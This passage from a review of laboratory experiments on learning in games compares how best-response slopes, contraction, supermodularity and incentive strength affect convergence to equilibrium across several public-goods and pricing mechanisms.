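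Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, tested a version of Varian's compensation mechanism. Player 1 makes a product that harms player 2. Player 1 announces p₁, the compensation player 2 will receive per unit, while player 2 announces p₂, the tax player 1 will pay per unit. Player 1 then sees p₂ and chooses how much to produce. If the two prices differ, player 1 loses a(p₁ − p₂)² points and player 2 loses b(p₁ − p₂)². In equilibrium both prices are 16, whatever a and b are.

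Player 1's best response is to match p₂, so its slope is always 1. With the costs in the experiment, the slope of player 2's best response is (b − 20)/(b + 40), and the game is supermodular when b is at least 20.

The subjects were 324 students in 27 sessions of 12. They played 60 rounds with a new random partner each time, chose whole-number prices from 0 to 40, and knew both payoff functions. The table shows the last 20 rounds of the four treatments with a = 20.

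| b | Player 2's slope | Player 1 chose exactly 16 | Player 2 chose exactly 16 | Player 1 chose 15 to 17 | Player 2 chose 15 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 5% | 6% | 30% | 30% |
| 18 | −0.03 | 13% | 20% | 46% | 61% |
| 20 | 0 | 25% | 28% | 48% | 58% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 22% | 32% | 44% | 65% |

Raising b from 0 to 18 or 20 significantly increased exact equilibrium play by both players. Neither crossing the threshold from 18 to 20 nor doubling b from 20 to 40 made a significant difference, although the change from 18 to 20 came close to a significant effect on player 1's exact play (p = 0.064). Results also varied a lot between sessions. In one of the five sessions at b = 20, player 2s chose 16 less than 2 percent of the time.

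The slopes explain why the threshold mattered so little. Player 2's slope is −0.03 just below it and 0 at it, and a change of sign in such a small slope should hardly affect play. At the threshold, 16 is also player 2's best price whatever player 1 does, so this treatment tests the effect of a dominant strategy as much as the effect of supermodularity.

A lack of contraction does not explain the poor result at b = 0. The product of the two slopes is −0.5 there and closer to zero in the other three treatments, so the game is contractive in suitable units in all four, ignoring the limits on prices and output. Cournot play at b = 0 would cut errors to one hundredth of their initial size in 14 rounds. Random mistakes don't explain the result either. If both players made errors of the same size around their best responses, prices would vary only 15 to 30 percent more at b = 0 than at b = 20, but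 the frequency of exact equilibrium play differed more than fourfold. More time might not have helped either. In Chen and Gazzale's simulations with a learning model fitted to the data, 57 percent of player 2s are within 1 of equilibrium in round 500 at b = 0, compared with 83 to 93 percent in the other three treatments.

Steeper incentives may account for part of the improvement. Player 2 loses (40 + b)d² points by setting a price d away from the best response, so moving from b = 0 to b = 20 raised the loss from a given error by half. But moving from 20 to 40 raised it by another third without a significant gain in convergence. Chen and Gazzale also varied a, which changes player 1's loss from an error but neither player's slope. Doubling a from 10 to 20 raised player 1's rate of exact equilibrium play from 4 to 5 percent at b = 0, and from 13 to 25 percent at b = 20 (p = 0.064). Steeper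 incentives alone therefore did little at b = 0, where player 2's slope was −0.5.

Higher penalties might also make matching prices a more obvious choice. Chen and Gazzale found that a model predicted behaviour significantly better when it assumed that player 2 best responds to a forecast than when it assumed that player 2 matches the forecast. Once they controlled for what matching costs player 2, the treatments no longer differed significantly in how often player 2 matched.

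Cooperation is a harder confound to dismiss. The prices that maximise the players' joint profit are 24 and 12 at b = 0, but 19.2 and 14.4 at b = 20, so subjects who leaned towards cooperation would have moved closer to 16 as b rose. Random rematching made cooperation difficult to sustain but did not rule it out.

An earlier experiment by Cox and Walker, which Chen and Gazzale summarise, separates the two conditions better. Subjects played two Cournot duopolies, both supermodular if we reverse the order on one firm's output. The first has a single equilibrium, which is stable under Cournot play. The second has an unstable equilibrium in the interior and two more on the boundary, so it cannot be contractive. Subjects settled at the equilibrium of the first game after a few rounds, but in the second they played neither the interior equilibrium nor the boundary ones. This is consistent with Milgrom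 and Roberts's theorem, which in the second game only bounds play between the boundary equilibria, but supermodularity alone did not make play converge.

### Raising the penalty in Groves and Ledyard's mechanism

Chen and Plott (1996) found in *The Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* that the penalty rate γ alone explained nearly 70 percent of their data, and that subjects settled into Cournot behaviour faster and more steadily when γ was high.

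Chen and Tang then tested seven groups of five players at γ = 1 and seven at γ = 100, each for 100 rounds. The groups with the higher penalty came much closer to equilibrium, were more stable and achieved higher efficiency. Chen and Tang also tested Walker's mechanism in the same setting, and it did worse than both.

In *A behavioral model for mechanism design*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2011) used later experiments at the California Institute of Technology to study how the speed of convergence depends on γ. Healy and Mathevet interpret both sets of results as showing no convergence at γ = 1, very slow convergence at 10 and rapid convergence from 30 upwards. Since the game is supermodular only from γ = 80, they take this as evidence that contraction is a useful predictor of stability in the laboratory.

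The claim about γ = 10 is the least certain, because Healy and Mathevet list only 1, 30, 50, 100 and 260 as tested values. They also describe convergence as generally faster at higher γ, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it begins to slow at γ = 260. In Arifovic and Ledyard's learning model, the time until play first converges falls and then rises as γ increases, and their experimental data show the same U-shape qualitatively.

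The table lists this reading alongside the slopes and the incentives. The last two columns show how much a player loses by sending a message one unit away from the best response, for the lowest and highest values of B, which measures how quickly a player's marginal value of the public good falls.

| γ | Reported convergence | Largest absolute slope | Most rounds Cournot play needs to cut errors to 1/100 | Cost of an error, B = 1 | Cost of an error, B = 8 |
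|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3.76 | No guarantee | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| 10 | Very slow | 2.33 | No guarantee | 5 | 12 |
| 30 | Rapid | 1 | No guarantee from the row test | 13 | 20 |
| 50 | Rapid | 0.76 | 17 | 21 | 28 |
| 100 | Rapid | 0.88 | 36 | 41 | 48 |
| 260 | Rapid, first signs of slowing | 0.95 | 95 | 105 | 112 |

(At γ = 30 the game only just fails the row test. It passes in other units if at least one player has B below 8.)

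Between γ = 1 and γ = 100, the cost of an error rises 29-fold for a player with B = 1 and nearly sixfold for one with B = 8. Chen and Tang's comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of slopes from that of incentives. The U-shape is more informative, because contraction predicts the eventual slowdown, as the largest slope rises towards 1 at high γ. Incentives alone should make convergence keep getting faster as γ rises, since errors keep getting more expensive.

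Contraction is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, so slow convergence at γ = 10 would not contradict Healy and Mathevet's theorem, but it would tell us something about how subjects learn. Suppose five identical players start from the same message, and let s be the slope of each player's best response to the others' average. Cournot play converges only if s is between −1 and 1. If the players instead respond to the average of the last k rounds, they converge whenever s is between −k and 1, because averaging makes each correction more gradual.

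With B = 8, s is −2.33 at γ = 10 and −3.76 at γ = 1, so in both cases Cournot play diverges and five-period best response converges. The five-period rule needs about 50 rounds to cut errors by a factor of 100 at γ = 10 and about 165 rounds at γ = 1. In a 100-round experiment, play would appear to converge slowly at γ = 10 and hardly at all at γ = 1, roughly as Healy and Mathevet describe.

### How much of the past subjects use

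Healy found evidence for such averaging by testing five public goods mechanisms in the same environment, with subjects who knew only their own preferences. The k-period rule fit the data best with k = 5 and predicted subjects' choices significantly better than equilibrium did. Play came close to equilibrium in Groves and Ledyard's mechanism and in a voluntary contribution mechanism. It did not systematically converge in Walker's mechanism or under a proportional tax, and Walker's mechanism was so unstable that subjects often ended up with less than they started with.

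The fifth mechanism was a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Only half the choices were honest. The rest clustered around other reports that paid just as well given what the other players had been doing, so adaptive players had no reason to abandon them. Healy cites a two-player experiment by Cason and colleagues with a similar result. About half of the pairs played the dominant-strategy equilibrium when other reports could pay equally well, but 81 percent reported truthfully when honesty was strictly better.

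The length of players' memory varies between experiments and is not always five rounds. In most of Chen and Gazzale's treatments, the best-fitting version of stochastic fictitious play gave old rounds almost as much weight as recent ones. Chen and Plott also found that responses to the average of all past rounds fitted the data better than responses to the last round alone.

The experimental evidence is also mixed on whether subjects forecast opponents' play at all. Chen and Tang found that reinforcement learning models, in which players repeat actions that have earned high payoffs, fitted better than a form of fictitious play. Arifovic and Ledyard (2004), in *Scaling Up Learning Models in Public Good Games*, found that reinforcement learning reproduced human play poorly in three Groves–Ledyard mechanisms. A model of *individual evolutionary learning*, in which each player keeps a changing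 pool of candidate strategies, did significantly better.

No model in Chen and Gazzale's comparison predicted individual prices well. On a measure of error where choosing at random scores 0.976, the three learning models averaged between 0.90 and 0.96 in each treatment. Assuming equilibrium play did far worse, scoring between 1.66 and 1.90. The learning models may describe which direction play moves, but they leave most of the variation in individual choices unexplained.

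### What it costs to be out of equilibrium

*Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012) compared Walker's, Kim's and Chen's mechanisms. Nine groups of three students played each mechanism for 40 rounds, and nine more groups played Chen's mechanism with lower penalties. Members of a group stayed together and knew only their own valuations. Every mechanism had the efficient level of the public good, 9 units, as its equilibrium level.

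Walker's mechanism is unstable under Cournot play. Kim's is stable but not supermodular, and Chen's is supermodular in both versions. The table's second column gives the factor, calculated from the payoff functions, by which Cournot play eventually multiplies errors each round. The third gives how much payoff a player loses by requesting an amount of the public good one unit away from the best response, holding the player's other message fixed. The errors and the share of members who were worse off than without the mechanism are averages over the last ten rounds, and the budget imbalances are medians over the last 30.

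| Mechanism | Cournot factor | Cost of an error | Error in requests | Error in level | Members worse off | Budget imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 28% | 0 |
| Kim | 0.82 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 6% | 38 |
| Chen, low penalties | 0.25 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 29% | 368 |
| Chen, high penalties | 0.74 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 43% | 465 |

Walker's mechanism did worst on both measures of convergence, as its instability would suggest. But slopes do not predict the ranking of the stable mechanisms. Cournot play would converge much faster with Chen's low penalties than with the high ones, yet the high-penalty groups, who lost about twice as much from an error, came significantly closer to equilibrium after the first ten rounds. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that steeper incentives can matter more than smaller slopes in a stable game.

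Kim's mechanism also bears on how much stability a designer needs. Cournot play converges under this mechanism, so the linear best responses contract in some norm. But the matrix of absolute slopes has an eigenvalue of 4/3, so the game fails the row test in every choice of units, and the theory would not guarantee convergence if players responded to different parts of the past. Subjects nevertheless moved closer to equilibrium, and their levels of the public good were about as close to 9 as the levels under Chen's high penalties.

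The mechanisms differed most in the gap between taxes and costs. Over the last 20 rounds, groups using Chen's mechanism with high penalties produced an average surplus of 190 from the public good, out of a possible 243, but the gap averaged 971. Kim's mechanism produced nearly the same surplus with an average gap of 48. In Chen's mechanism, members also pay for other members' inaccurate predictions. With high penalties, a prediction that is wrong by 5 costs each of the other two members 100, so small errors in messages can produce very large taxes. Van Essen and colleagues therefore rate Kim's mechanism above Chen's, although messages came closest to equilibrium under Chen's.

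### Positive and negative feedback of the same size

Experiments on price forecasts change the sign of the slope relating the price to the average forecast, while keeping its size and the reward for accuracy the same. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues studied such markets in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). Their earlier report, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), describes 78 participants in 13 markets of six, who earned more for more accurate forecasts.

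If f is the average forecast, Kirchkamp's *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback”* gives the two price rules, apart from a random term, as

- negative feedback: p = (20/21)(123 − f);
- positive feedback: p = (20/21)(3 + f).

The equilibrium price is 60 under both rules, and the slope is −0.95 under negative feedback and 0.95 under positive feedback. Negative feedback resembles a commodity market, where producers who expect a high price produce more and so push it down. Positive feedback resembles an asset market, where people who expect a high price buy and so push it up.

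Prices converged quickly to 60 under negative feedback, but under positive feedback they did not converge and tended to oscillate slowly around 60. Both games are contractive with the same modulus, so contraction alone does not distinguish them. With bounded forecasts, the positive-feedback game is also supermodular with a single equilibrium, so it had the stronger theoretical guarantee despite its worse results. The negative-feedback game is not supermodular under any order, because its six players all respond negatively to one another.

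The sign of the feedback matters because of how people use past prices. If all participants forecast that the last price will recur, errors take 95 rounds to fall to one hundredth of their initial size under either kind of feedback. If they forecast the average of the last five prices, the same reduction takes about 19 rounds under negative feedback and about 285 under positive feedback. Averaging speeds convergence under negative feedback because high and low prices partly cancel, but slows it under positive feedback because the average preserves old errors.

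The slopes are equal in magnitude only if participants ignore their own influence on the average. If a participant takes it into account, the slope with respect to the other five's average forecast is −0.68 under negative feedback and 0.94 under positive feedback. The negative-feedback game then also contracts faster, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of the feedback's sign.

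Shared mistakes also have very different effects under the two kinds of feedback. If everyone always forecasts 1 more than the last price, the price settles at 80 under positive feedback and about 59.5 under negative feedback. Heemeijer and colleagues found that participants' forecasts were strongly coordinated and identified this as an important reason for the difference between the treatments.

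The oscillations also suggest that participants did not learn as Milgrom and Roberts assume. In the positive-feedback game, if all recent forecasts are above 60, every justified response is also above 60. Apart from random shocks, adaptive players could cross 60 only while they still gave weight to older forecasts on the other side. People who extrapolate a trend can cross 60 without giving weight to those older forecasts.

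This experiment points in the opposite direction from Healy and Mathevet's suggestion, based on the Groves–Ledyard data, that positive slopes make convergence faster than negative ones. In the Groves–Ledyard experiments, slopes become positive only as the penalty rises, so whenever slopes are positive, errors also reduce payoffs more. The forecasting experiment does not have this confound.

The size of a positive slope still strongly affects how fast play converges. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, note that choices in repeated guessing games typically converge quickly to equilibrium, while prices under positive feedback converge very slowly, if at all. In the usual guessing game, players guess two thirds of the average guess. If we ignore a player's own influence on the average, the slope is 0.67 in this game, compared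 with 0.95 in the price experiments, so Cournot play cuts errors to one hundredth in 12 rounds instead of 95.

### A dominance-solvable game that did not converge

Sefton and Yavas (1996) tested Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, which is dominance solvable. Healy and Mathevet report that subjects did not move towards the equilibrium over 14 rounds. They infer that people learn to respect repeated deletion of dominated strategies slowly or not at all, and see this as a limitation of any mechanism that relies on it.

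Fourteen rounds are too few to distinguish slow convergence from no convergence. Adaptive players abandon dominated actions one step of deletion at a time. If subjects respond to the last five rounds, the first five rounds only supply a history, so the first step takes effect in round 6, the second in round 11, and the third not until round 16, after the experiment has ended. A mechanism that needs many steps of deletion could therefore show little movement even if every subject learned adaptively. But subjects learning this way should at least have abandoned the actions that the first two steps remove.
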